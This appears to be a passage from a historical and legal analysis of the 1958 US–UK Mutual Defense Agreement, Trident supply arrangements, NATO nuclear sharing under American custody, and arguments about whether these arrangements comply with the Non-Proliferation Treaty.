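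- The agreement had to lie before Congress for sixty days while it was in session. Within that time both houses could stop it by a concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto.

Congress cut the waiting period to thirty days for the rest of its current term, which helped the nearly finished US–UK agreement. According to Hansard, Macmillan told the Commons on 8 July that Britain could gain nothing until the thirty days had passed. George Brown, for the opposition, asked whether Parliament would have the same chance as Congress to discuss the agreement. He also feared that Britain might give up its Calder Hall secrets and the Americans would then not release what it had expected in exchange. Macmillan declined to comment in detail before members had read the text.

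The substantial progress test did not apply to everything:

| What the United States could provide | Substantial progress required? | Special condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design information | Yes | Necessary to improve the ally's weapons |
| Nuclear material for weapons | Yes | Necessary to improve the ally's weapons |
| Non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | Yes | To improve training and readiness |
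| Other non-nuclear parts of weapon systems | No | No significant help in designing or making weapons |
| Information for defense planning, training and delivery systems | No | Only for those military purposes |
| Military reactors, their fuel and design information | No | None beyond the general gates |

In principle, an ally with no weapons program could qualify for a submarine reactor, but the amendment kept it illegal to transfer a complete atomic weapon to any ally.

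### Why only Britain passed

Congress did not name Britain in the law, but in 1958 Britain was the only American ally that had tested a nuclear weapon. The amendment does not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee explained in its report on the bill that a few tests would not be enough. It expected an ally to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, with its own laboratories, factories and test site.

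A test like this let Congress help an existing nuclear power without creating a new one. The Declaration had promised collaboration with "other friendly countries" but had also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. A law that let the President give bomb designs to any trusted ally would have abandoned the second aim to pursue the first. For the same reason, the amendment let allies that failed the test receive parts of weapon systems only if these did not help them much to design or build a bomb. Within a year Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had concluded more restricted agreements.

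The general wording was also diplomatically useful. Dulles had not wanted to advertise a two-country monopoly, and American officials could now tell other allies that the law set the same conditions for everyone. Those allies could see that only Britain met them. They could also see the awkward implication that a country had to build nuclear weapons without American help before it could receive any help with them.

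### What changed American policy

Eisenhower wanted to reopen cooperation because he had thought the McMahon Act a mistake for years. Sputnik probably explains the timing, and Britain's weapons explain why it was the country to benefit. British officials later recalled that many American scientists, defense officials and intelligence officers agreed with Eisenhower and worked quietly with their British counterparts to end the Act. This account is plausible but hard to check, because it rests partly on confidential letters and the memories of people who had wanted cooperation, and the Act gave Americans a good reason not to put such views on paper. The historian Timothy Botti describes the long effort in *The Long Wait*.

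The timing supports the view that alarm about the Soviet Union prompted the change. The Declaration came only three weeks after Sputnik, and The Harvard Crimson's *America Britain to Pool Atomic Rocket* (1957) reported that the leaders were holding a strategy conference on how to counter Russia. Brown describes how the American defense establishment suddenly felt vulnerable and the British prime minister shrewdly took advantage of this. Reluctant legislators could now support the exchange as a response to the Soviet Union, whereas in 1956 it had looked like a favour to Britain.

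Sputnik alone does not explain why the United States reopened cooperation. The exchange on military reactors had resumed eight months before the launch. The first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and a Soviet thermonuclear test in 1953 had also shocked Washington, but neither led the United States to share weapon designs. And if Congress had simply wanted to pool Western talent against the Soviet Union, it would have had no reason to exclude every ally but one from weapons work.

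The argument from British achievement accounts better for that exclusion. Secrecy loses much of its purpose once an ally has discovered the secret itself, and by 1957 the American rules had become slightly absurd. A letter from the Department of Defense (1957), dated 22 January, concerned data that the US Air Force expected to gather from Britain's tests that spring. Officials had not cleared the part about weapon design for release to the United Kingdom, although the weapons were British.

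The Grapple X test of 8 November cannot have caused the American promise to seek new legislation, because Eisenhower and Dulles had already agreed to do so on 22 October. Britain's thermonuclear program had by then produced only two weak explosions, and Washington was well placed to know this, because the British had arranged to fly American observers to the test area in May. Grapple X may well have helped in Congress the following spring, when the Joint Committee was deciding how much progress to demand. Even then, the Americans did not know how good British designs were. At one of the technical meetings after the agreement came into force, a British scientist described two recent devices and the American side called a recess, apparently surprised by how much the British knew about boosting fission bombs with fusion fuel. British achievements also cannot explain the American help with submarines,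 since Britain did not yet have a submarine reactor of its own.

Britain's first nuclear test in 1952 did not persuade the United States to share its fission designs, which suggests that an ally's success was not enough to end secrecy. The United States already had a large stock of fission weapons and was about to test a thermonuclear one. Asked about exchanges with Britain, a congressman replied, "We would be trading a horse for a rabbit." Britain had very little to offer in return at the time, and doubts about its security after the Fuchs case made the trade look worse. By 1958 Britain had a hydrogen bomb, a bomber force and a civil reactor program that American companies envied, and the United States was less sure of its lead over the Soviet Union. It is hard to say whether Britain's progress or America's loss of confidence counted for more.

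A more suspicious explanation is that the Americans shared their secrets to limit and steer British forces. After meeting British experts in October 1957, Strauss declared that Britain should get out of the nuclear weapons business. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, American officials correctly believed that the British wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union alone if Washington did not come to their aid. Macmillan was determined to "stay in the nuclear club", so the Americans could not expect to talk him out of it, but they could hope to draw the British force into joint plans. This would also help explain why they had less interest in sharing in 1952, when Britain had no modern bombers to influence. Melissen stresses that Britain's bargaining position was weak and writes that its negotiators had to swallow "one deception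 after another". *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016), a master's thesis based on newly released British papers, concludes that the 1958 treaty ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent.

Britain's later dependence on American technology is weak evidence of what the Americans intended in 1958. Strauss himself went on to help the agreement through, and Macmillan thanked him for it in June. The amendment allowed the United States to give Britain weapon designs only if they were necessary to improve Britain's own ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons. Congress would hardly have set that condition if it had mainly wanted to hold the British program back.

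## How the Mutual Defense Agreement works

The Mutual Defense Agreement came into force on 4 August 1958, a month after the two governments signed it. The original text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), has only twelve articles. Its conditions follow the new American law closely. The governments have amended the agreement many times, most importantly in 1959 and 2024.

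### What the articles allow

Article I applies the American law's general tests of security and mutual defense to sharing by either country, and lets the country that holds the secret make each decision. Britain can therefore ask for a design but has no automatic right to one.

Article II divides information into two classes:

- For defense planning, training, assessing enemy capabilities, developing delivery systems and designing military reactors, the two governments jointly determine what is necessary.
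- For other classified information about atomic weapons, including their design, the sender alone decides, after consulting the recipient. It must find that the information is necessary to improve the recipient's "atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability".

The condition on weapon information rules out requests made only from curiosity. It also means that Britain must keep a capability that American help can improve, and it would struggle to meet the condition if it closed its weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, made a similar point in oral evidence to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, describing the agreement as "premised upon the UK's status as an independent nuclear power" (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024).

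Under Article V, neither country may transfer an atomic weapon to the other, so the American bombs that British aircraft carried in this period stayed in American custody. The recipient may use what it receives only for defense plans that serve the two countries' mutual interests. Under Article IV, the sender does not guarantee that a drawing is accurate or complete, so the recipient bears the risk of using it. Article III authorized the sale of one submarine reactor.

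Article VI addresses the doubts about British vetting that had blocked cooperation for years. Neither government may let its protection of shared secrets fall below the standard in effect when the agreement began. The sender can also specify which categories of people may see an item and how widely the recipient may distribute it.

Article VII governs onward transfer to third countries. In 1958, Britain could pass American information to a third country only if the United States authorised it or had told Britain that the country already had the same information. The same rule applied to British information held by the United States. A later, stricter version requires the United States, before authorising Britain to pass something on, to confirm that it has met all the requirements of its own law for giving the item to that country directly. For example, if American law bars the United States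 from giving France a warhead design, it cannot authorise Britain to do so either.

The later text also covers nuclear material that has been mixed into the recipient's stock and can no longer be identified. The recipient may put the mixture to other uses if it keeps back an equivalent amount. No comparable rule exists for ideas. After more than sixty years of exchange, British designers probably cannot say exactly which parts of their knowledge are purely British, so the American veto may apply more widely in practice than the wording suggests.

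The 1958 agreement gave Britain knowledge but, apart from the submarine reactor, little hardware. In May 1959 the governments added Article III bis. Macmillan explained in Hansard that Britain could now buy components of atomic weapons and weapon systems, "other than the actual warheads", and that nuclear materials could move in both directions. The components must not contain plutonium or enriched uranium. Britain can receive nuclear material for its weapons only under the same test of necessity as design information.

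This trade continues. The Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, counted 955 non-nuclear weapon parts that the United States sent to Britain in 2020–2023, or about 240 a year, according to Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024).

### The first exchange and Red Snow

Eisenhower had to approve the first disclosures himself. On 19 August 1958 the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to him jointly, proposing what the United States should tell the British at an opening meeting and asking for the security determination that the new law required. He authorised the disclosures two days later, and the two sides met in Washington from 27 to 29 August.

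Vance (1958), in *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, reported that the Americans had kept to what the President had authorised. Some of the British information paralleled the Americans', but the British also described the general state of their weapons development and explained what they still needed. The leading representatives signed a report listing the British requirements and the subjects both sides wanted to discuss next. They planned another meeting in Albuquerque, New Mexico, from 15 September, and Vance told Eisenhower that it would soon require a new determination. Eisenhower's first approval had covered one list of subjects for one meeting, and the British had to reveal their gaps before the Americans prepared the next list.

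At the September talks the Americans described several of their weapons, including the Mark 28 bomb. Its thermonuclear warhead, the W28, was compact and could yield about a megaton. Britain obtained the design but could not buy the finished warhead because of the ban on transferring weapons. Aldermaston therefore adapted the W28 to British explosives, materials and manufacturing methods, and named its version Red Snow. It was lighter and more powerful than the large fission warhead it replaced. From 1961 British bombers carried it in a free-fall bomb, Yellow Sun Mark 2, and later in the Blue Steel missile.

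Red Snow is a clear case of the highest level of sharing, since Britain received the knowledge to make a weapon and then made it. American assistance gave Aldermaston a better weapon than it could have produced as quickly alone. Britain therefore no longer needed the thermonuclear designs it had just tested in the Pacific, though those tests had helped it qualify for the assistance. It put them aside and gave up developing its own line of designs.

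### The joint working groups

Permanent joint working groups now handle much of the technical exchange. Each covers one subject and brings together specialists from Aldermaston and the American nuclear weapons establishment. In 2002 a minister listed the groups in Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*, with subjects including nuclear materials, energetic materials such as explosives, warhead electrical components, weapons engineering, warhead physics and nuclear counter-terrorism technology. The groups were numbered from 6 to at least 36 with many gaps, so the governments had evidently closed or merged some over the years.

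The subjects covered under the agreement have changed as the work has changed. A parliamentary answer lists those covered since 1973, including test diagnostics, the measurement of what happens in a nuclear explosion (Hansard, 2003). A second answer that year, which covers only the period since 1997, omits test diagnostics (Hansard, 2003). Britain held its last nuclear test in 1991. The later list includes computational technology and laboratory plasma physics, which help designers study warheads without exploding them.

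The published lists give subjects but no results, so outsiders cannot judge how much each side gains. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that few people are qualified for this research, and that two separate scientific communities can bring fresh perspectives to each other's problems. The Americans plausibly benefit from this too, because a secret laboratory cannot send its work to outside reviewers. However, Pitt-Rashid conceded that Britain receives more materials and goods than it sends.

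The flow of information has also shrunk before. According to a memo cited in NonProArchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971. Britain held no nuclear tests for most of that period. The treaty remained in force throughout, but it did not guarantee much help. British officials still worried in the 1980s that the Americans could cut them off.

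### Plutonium for uranium and tritium

Article III bis also made a large barter possible. Britain's reactors produced more plutonium than its own weapons needed, but it had limited capacity to enrich uranium and needed tritium for its warheads. The United States could supply both and wanted plutonium. Official British figures released in 2000 give these totals for 1960 to 1979:

| Britain sent | Britain received |
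|---|---|
| 5.37 tonnes of plutonium | 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium |
| | 6.7 kilograms of tritium |

Britain sent an average of nearly 270 kilograms of plutonium a year. The total would have been enough for roughly a thousand fission weapons, by the common rule of thumb of about five kilograms each. The amount of tritium was much smaller, but a warhead needs only a few grams.

The plutonium that the United States acquired would also last far longer than the tritium that Britain received. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, compared with about twelve years for tritium. If Britain had received all 6.7 kilograms of tritium in 1960, only about 2.3 kilograms would have remained in 1979. Britain would have to replace the tritium as it decayed, and it later made its own at the Chapelcross reactors in Scotland.

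The barter gave Britain something to offer in a relationship where it otherwise received more than it gave. It also saved each country from building plants that the other already had. Roosevelt and Churchill had made the same argument against duplication in the Quebec Agreement, but now both countries had plants to bargain with.

### Missiles from Skybolt to Trident

The MDA's definition of an atomic weapon excludes the missile or aircraft that carries it, if this is a separable part, so Britain has bought its missiles under other arrangements. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, and agreed to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight, and to fit it with British warheads. But Skybolt failed its early tests and became expensive. The Kennedy administration cancelled it in late 1962, which left Britain without the missile its future nuclear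 force depended on.

Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December and persuaded him to provide Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. In return, Britain agreed to assign its Polaris force to NATO, except when the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. The exception let Macmillan describe the force as independent.

The two governments settled the terms in the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963. The United States would sell missiles without warheads, along with launching and fire-control equipment, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain also paid a 5 percent surcharge on the missiles toward their development. Its first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. In the early 1980s the governments extended the agreement to Trident, the missile Britain uses today. The *ICDP Agreements List* from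 HMRC, the British tax authority, still includes both the Polaris Sales Agreement and the MDA under the Common Missile Program.

Polaris deliveries went ahead in the same years that the United States cut back its help with weapon technology. This suggests that a sale with agreed prices and delivery dates can give an ally steadier support than a general promise to share whatever the sender finds necessary.

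Britain bought rights to 58 Trident missiles in a pool that it shares with the US Navy, and no particular missile belongs to it permanently. In a briefing, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026) states that Britain leases the missiles. The arrangement is legally a purchase, but in practice it works much like a lease, because British submarines have to return to King's Bay, Georgia, to have their missiles maintained and replaced.

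| Part of the force | Where it comes from | Main arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Assembled in Britain, with some American non-nuclear parts | MDA |
| Missile | The American-run pool at King's Bay | Polaris Sales Agreement |
| Fire-control system | An American company, General Dynamics | Polaris Sales Agreement |
| Submarine | Built in Britain | British program |
| Submarine reactor | Built in Britain, with the benefit of American technology | British program and MDA |

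Britain therefore has more access to some parts of the same weapon system than to others. It can make the warhead, but the United States supplies the missile fully built and overhauls it.

### From renewal every ten years to a permanent treaty

Most of the MDA has never had an expiry date, but Article III bis allowed transfers only until a fixed deadline. From the 1980s, the governments renewed that article every ten years. Each renewal also gave them a chance to revise other articles and gave critics a chance to object. *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) records that in 2004 the British government declined to give campaigners an official copy of the current text, and they assembled one from public American sources.

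The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2014) moved the deadline from 2014 to 2024. It also widened Article III from a single submarine reactor to any that the governments agreed on. On 25 July 2024, the governments signed another amendment that removed the deadline. It came into force on 14 November, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

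| Subject | 2014 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of materials and weapon parts | Until 31 December 2024 | No end date |
| Reactor transfers | From the United States to Britain | In either direction |
| Vessels | Submarines | All naval vessels |
| Reactor information | Design, manufacture and operation | Also research, development, maintenance, regulation and disposal |
| Damage from transferred reactors | Britain covers American liability, including to third parties | The recipient gives up its own claims against the sender |
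| Disputes | No specific procedure | Consultation between the governments only |

The immediate effect of the naval changes is smaller than it looks. Pitt-Rashid said that Britain had no current plan to send reactor technology to the United States, and that the amendment refers to naval vessels because the American facilities do not serve only submarines. The change on liability is more concrete. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes it as replacing the British indemnity with a cross-waiver. If a transferred reactor injured someone outside the United States, the treaty would no longer require Britain to cover American liability to that person.

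Peers were more concerned about scrutiny. Pitt-Rashid had described many of the amendments as "housekeeping", but withdrew the word when Lord Boateng asked whether it fitted removing a regular occasion for parliamentary review. Pitt-Rashid also conceded that keeping the deadline would be no "great disadvantage", although he expected the United States to object. In UK Parliament's *UK’s nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024), the committee asked the government to report to Parliament on the agreement every ten years. Such a report would restore some scrutiny, but Parliament would no longer have a periodic renewal that it could refuse to approve.

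"Permanent" also overstates what Britain gained, because the United States can still refuse a particular delivery without ending the treaty. Materials and parts pass only in quantities, at times and on terms "as may be agreed". Under the current text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), either government can also end Article II, which covers the exchange of information, on one year's notice. Before 2024, the transfers would have ended if either government had failed to act, but now they continue unless a government decides to stop them.

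### Can Britain use and maintain its force alone?

The British government calls its deterrent operationally independent. Pitt-Rashid told the committee that it was "under complete political control of the British Prime Minister". The order to fire goes from the Prime Minister to a British crew using British communications and codes. The missile navigates by internal sensors and star sightings, so the United States could not stop it by switching off satellite navigation. No public evidence shows that a hidden American veto exists, though one would be difficult to disprove.

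Britain is much less independent in maintaining the force. The Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry that included former defense and foreign ministers, concluded in 2014 that the force would probably last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all cooperation. Missiles already aboard submarines would keep working at first, but Britain has no equivalent of King's Bay to service them. It could eventually build one or develop another missile, but this would be very expensive and would probably take too long to avoid a gap. The warheads would be a smaller problem because Britain maintains them itself, though it would have to replace American parts with substitutes.

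If Britain turned to France as a new partner, it would still need American consent to pass on information it had received from the United States. The 2024 text keeps the rules on security and onward transfer in force for shared information even after the agreement ends, though Britain could go on using that information for its own defense.

Critics also see dependence in the timing of new weapons. The United States is developing the W93 warhead, and Britain is developing its own replacement warhead, Astraea. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* quotes Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that builds warheads, describing the programs as "closely aligned". The London Review of Books' *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience* argues that Britain has no need for a new warhead and is following the US Navy's timetable. It also quotes George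 Robertson, a former British defence secretary and NATO secretary-general, who called British military dependence on the United States "no longer tenable".

Parallel warhead programs are not enough to prove that Britain is subordinate to the United States, because both countries' warheads have to fit the same missile and warheads age regardless of what the US Navy wants. The shared missile does limit Britain's choices, though. If the Americans change it or the equipment around the warhead, Britain has to adapt or pay for an alternative.

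Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that it saves money and that the United States has its own reasons to continue. Pitt-Rashid said it had certainly saved Britain a lot over the decades but could not give a figure. When Boateng pressed him, he accepted that the United States subsidised Britain's nuclear capability on balance, but said Britain also subsidised the American side to some extent. When George W. Bush asked Congress to extend the agreement in 2004, he said it was in the American interest to help Britain maintain "a credible nuclear force". According to NonProArchive, the main motive for cooperation today is political rather than technical. If so, Britain's technical achievements offer the arrangement limited protection from a president who values the alliance less.

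A sudden cut-off still seems unlikely, because it would damage a force that the United States counts as part of NATO's defenses. Dependence is more likely to make British leaders hesitate to oppose Washington on other matters, though outsiders can rarely observe that kind of influence. The evidence suggests that British independence is fairly limited, since Britain can decide alone to fire but cannot keep the present force going for long without American help.

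### Does the agreement break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which came ten years after the MDA, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including Britain and the United States. Article I bars those states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

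*What's behind the deepening US-UK nuclear weapon cooperation?*, by the British disarmament research group BASIC, argues that the MDA conflicts with Article I of the NPT. According to BASIC, governments have generally read the article in other cases as prohibiting transfers of warhead designs and essential components as well as whole weapons, and the US and UK exchange such designs and components. Before the 2004 renewal, BASIC and two other groups commissioned a legal opinion from Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, who concluded that it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the agreement would breach the NPT.

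The two governments reply that the MDA forbids the transfer of weapons and so is consistent with Article I. They have the better case on the wording. The ban on helping others make weapons guards against the spread of weapons to non-nuclear states, and Britain is not one. BASIC's broader reading fits cases where the recipient has no weapons, but it is harder to apply to exchanges between two states that the treaty already recognises as nuclear powers.

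The critics have a stronger case under Article VI, because a permanent arrangement for improving warheads fits awkwardly with a promise to work towards disarmament. UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), a motion signed by 27 members of Parliament, objected that the amendment made an "indefinite commitment" to collaborate on nuclear weapons, and cited both Article I and Article VI. Pitt-Rashid answered that Britain remained committed to negotiating in good faith, but offered to reply in writing when Lord German asked what it had done in the previous ten years.

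The governments can argue that maintaining existing weapons safely does not prevent negotiations, and that Article VI sets no date for giving them up. A breach is therefore difficult to prove from the MDA alone. Critics would also need to show that the two countries had failed to pursue disarmament in good faith, which depends on their wider conduct.

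## NATO nuclear sharing and American custody

Most NATO allies could not meet the substantial progress test, and American law forbade giving a complete nuclear weapon to any of them. But from the mid-1950s NATO planned to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, and European forces would have done much of the fighting. Under the compromise, known as nuclear sharing, the United States keeps bombs on allied territory in the custody of its own troops, and allied pilots train to drop them if the President releases them. The allies would help use the weapons, but they do not own them or learn how to make them.

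The first American warheads arrived in Europe in September 1954, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). After Sputnik, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed a formal system of stockpiles for NATO, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, accepted it in December 1957. By 1971 the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in seven countries in Europe.

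### What an ally signs and what it may know

American officials call the package of agreements with one ally a program of cooperation. It has three parts:

- An atomic cooperation agreement governs the exchange of information.
- A stockpile agreement covers bringing the weapons in, storing and guarding them, custody and release.
- A technical agreement between the two countries' military services gives detailed instructions. These texts are highly classified, but some code names have leaked out, including Toolchest for Germany and Stone Ax for Italy.

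The information agreement rests on Section 144b of the Atomic Energy Act. In 1954 Congress let the Department of Defense tell allies a weapon's size, weight, shape, yield and effects, and how to deliver it, as long as this revealed nothing important about the design of its nuclear components. The 1958 amendment let the department share whatever Restricted Data an ally needed for defense planning, training, assessing enemy capabilities and developing compatible delivery systems, even if this included some design information.

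NATO also has a collective agreement on atomic information, reproduced in Overheid.nl (1965), the Dutch government's legal database. The agreement repeats the four purposes, lets the United States decide what information is necessary for them, and rules out any transfer of weapons or their non-nuclear parts. When a country joins NATO, the President must make the usual risk finding and submit the agreement to Congress for the usual waiting period before sharing information with the new member.

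In practice, the limit on shared information depends on what a pilot needs to know. A pilot has to know how heavy the bomb is, how to arm and release it, and how far away to be when it explodes, but not the shape of the plutonium inside. PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), a volume from a Russian research institute, lists arming, safety devices, and command and control among the subjects the United States could discuss with its allies.

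From 1957 the United States separately supplied allies with missiles such as Honest John and Matador, which could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and with kits that let fighter-bombers carry atomic bombs. Even France, which was building its own bomb without American help, obtained an agreement to operate American weapons. Congress waived the usual waiting period in October 1961 so that the agreement could take effect at once, as the list of laws in Udell shows.

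American custody was supposed to keep nuclear sharing within the law. Under the 1957 system, warheads stayed separate from their delivery vehicles until the United States released them. At least one American custodian had to remain with each weapon at all times, including when crews loaded it on an aircraft. The host country was responsible for guarding the site.

Custody today depends less on a single person. The bombs are stored in vaults under the floors of hardened aircraft shelters and leave only for maintenance or loading. According to Defence24's Polish analysis *F-35A is not enough*, American munitions support squadrons at host bases, usually 125 to 150 people, maintain and protect the bombs until an authorised order arrives. The host supplies outer security, certified crews and aircraft. If it fails one of the recurring inspections, it loses its nuclear role until it passes.

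### Project E and Thor

Project E was one of two early forms of sharing that Britain tried while its own stockpile was small. Under the arrangement, which the British and American governments agreed to in 1957, American personnel stored and maintained American bombs at British airfields for British bombers to carry. It began to equip the main bomber force in 1958 and gave the Royal Air Force a usable arsenal years before British factories could have supplied one.

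American custody interfered with British war plans. In a crisis, the RAF intended to scatter its bombers across many airfields so that a Soviet attack could not destroy them together, but the American bombs had to stay with their custodians. Custody also meant that a large part of a force Britain called independent could not fight without an American decision. The RAF therefore dropped Project E for its strategic bombers in 1962, once it had enough high-yield bombs of its own. It kept American weapons for longer on aircraft assigned to NATO.

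The launch equipment for the Thor missiles, which Britain operated from 1959 to 1963, divided control in the same way. RAF crews manned the sixty missiles, which carried American warheads of more than a megaton. A British officer turned one key to launch the missile, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its officer.

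The dual-key system gave Britain more control than Project E did, because Britain held a real veto over a weapon on its own soil. The safeguard was still fairly crude, since the keys prevented one government from firing alone only if both officers were at their posts and neither took the other's key by force.

### An inspection and a lock

At the end of 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases to see how custody worked. The worst problem was the aircraft on quick reaction alert, which had allied pilots and stood loaded with bombs so that they could take off within minutes. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with the committee, later recalled a lone young American sentry with a rifle guarding such aircraft.

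The committee concluded that in many cases the controls existed more in theory than in practice. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it found that some allies could have launched the weapons on their own. It also found that the Department of Defense and the Joint Chiefs had made cooperation or stockpile agreements outside the recognised legal channels and without telling Congress. An American standing beside the bomb met the formal requirement for custody but could hardly have stopped a pilot who had decided to take off. If custody meant the power to prevent use, the United States had in effect given some allies the weapons that Congress had refused them.

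President Kennedy temporarily halted new deployments to allies. In June 1962 he ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The lock sits on or inside the weapon and prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. An ally that seized a locked bomb could not readily detonate it. Modern versions use codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

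Kristensen and colleagues repeat a claim by Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, that the locks were easy to bypass until 1977 because the code, eight zeros, was an open secret. Blair was describing Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States, so his story is poor evidence about bombs in Europe. More fundamentally, a government with weapons experts and plenty of time could defeat any lock by taking the bomb apart and reusing the material. The lock was still a great improvement on the sentry against a pilot, a mutinous unit or a government acting in a hurry.

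### From a request to a release

Coded locks let the United States prevent the weapons from being used, but the allies also wanted a say in whether the United States used them at all. American presidents would not accept an allied veto, but in the Athens Guidelines of 1962 the United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons "if time permitted". The allies acknowledged there might be very little time. The National Security Archive lists separate American commitments to consult Canada and, from the late 1960s, West Germany.

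The procedures that followed can be set out in four steps:

1. A request or proposal to use nuclear weapons goes to the allies through NATO's council or defence committee.
2. The allies give their views. Those of the countries most directly affected carry special weight: the ones providing the warheads, the aircraft or missiles, and the territory from which they would fly.
3. The President decides whether to release the weapons. NATO itself owns none and cannot authorise their use.
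4. The American squadron receives an authenticated order, unlocks the bombs and hands them over to the allied air force for its crews to deliver.

A 2022 NATO factsheet describes a stricter process, in which the Nuclear Planning Group gives explicit approval and both the US President and the British Prime Minister authorise the mission. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that this much consultation would survive a real crisis, and find it unclear why a British leader would have to authorise the use of American bombs. They may be right about the first point, because getting some thirty governments to agree on a nuclear strike during a war would be extraordinarily difficult.

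The host's strongest power under nuclear sharing is to refuse to fly the mission. American aircraft would then have to carry the bombs stored at its base, and the host could also object to those aircraft using its territory. It has a voice in decisions about other American nuclear weapons, but it cannot stop the President from using a missile submarine or a bomber based in the United States.

### The Multilateral Force and the Nuclear Planning Group

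In December 1960 the United States proposed a more ambitious answer to the same complaint, a Multilateral Force jointly owned by the participating allies. Kennedy and Macmillan endorsed the general idea at Nassau, and by 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles, each ship with a crew from at least three countries. American planners hoped above all to give West Germany a respectable share in nuclear defense, so that it would not want its own weapons.

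The US Navy ran a trial with a multinational crew on one of its destroyers, and the sailors managed well enough. The political problem was harder because the allies would have paid for much of the force while the United States kept a veto over firing. Giving up the veto might have brought West Germany closer to being able to fire nuclear weapons, a prospect that alarmed the Soviet Union and many Europeans. Britain was reluctant and France hostile, and President Johnson stopped pressing the plan at the end of 1964.

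NATO settled for consultation through the Nuclear Planning Group. The Washington Times' *Nuclear Planning Group* dates the group to December 1966 and describes the Multilateral Force as one of several earlier attempts to overcome the lack of information sharing. According to Forrester (2026) in *Strategic shift*, the group originally had four permanent members (the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany) and three seats that rotated among other allies. The rotation ended in 1979, and every NATO member except France now takes part. Defence ministers meet in the group under NATO's secretary general, with advice from a High Level Group that the United States always chairs.

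The Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany a permanent seat in discussions about when and how NATO might use nuclear weapons. This may have mattered more to West Germany than part-ownership of ships in the proposed Multilateral Force, which it could not have ordered to fire. The group also cost far less than the fleet would have and left American custody of the weapons intact. In 2023 the United States offered South Korea a similar Nuclear Consultative Group, without stationing any nuclear weapons there.

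### The dispute over Articles I and II

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them, and under Article II states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive either. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are parties without nuclear weapons but have American nuclear bombs on their territory, which raises the question of whether they receive weapons within the meaning of the treaty.

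The United States holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only what it expressly prohibits. The treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them, and in the American view neither is transferred while American troops keep custody, even if allies take part in consultation and planning. If NATO decided to go to war, the custodians might hand bombs to allied crews, but the United States argues that the treaty "would no longer be controlling" by then. It shared this interpretation with its allies in 1967 and made the Soviet Union aware of it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent it to the Senate in July 1968.

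Critics object most strongly to the last step. They point out that the treaty contains no exception for war, and argue that the ban would be worth little if it lapsed just when a state was most likely to want the weapons. They also argue that a country which equips aircraft, trains pilots and practises the mission every year has already acquired a form of indirect control. Most parties to the treaty had no role in the exchanges between Washington and Moscow, so critics see no reason why a private understanding should bind them.

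The negotiating record mostly supports the American position. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have ended NATO sharing by barring non-nuclear states from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. The final text does not ban taking part in their use. Kristensen and colleagues, summarising research by William Alberque, report that in 1966 the Soviets said they were not concerned about consultation, planning and training within NATO. The Americans assured them that they would never give up their veto over the launch of their own weapons. The two countries then wrote Articles I and II together to allow NATO's existing arrangements while keeping nuclear control out of West German hands. This was easier because the plan for a Multilateral Force had by then been effectively abandoned.

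The peacetime arrangements look lawful under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The case for handing over bombs in wartime is weaker, because it depends on an interpretation of when the treaty stops applying that the text does not support. The United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted the relevant articles, understood what NATO planned to do, but that is better evidence of their own intentions than of what a hundred other states agreed to.

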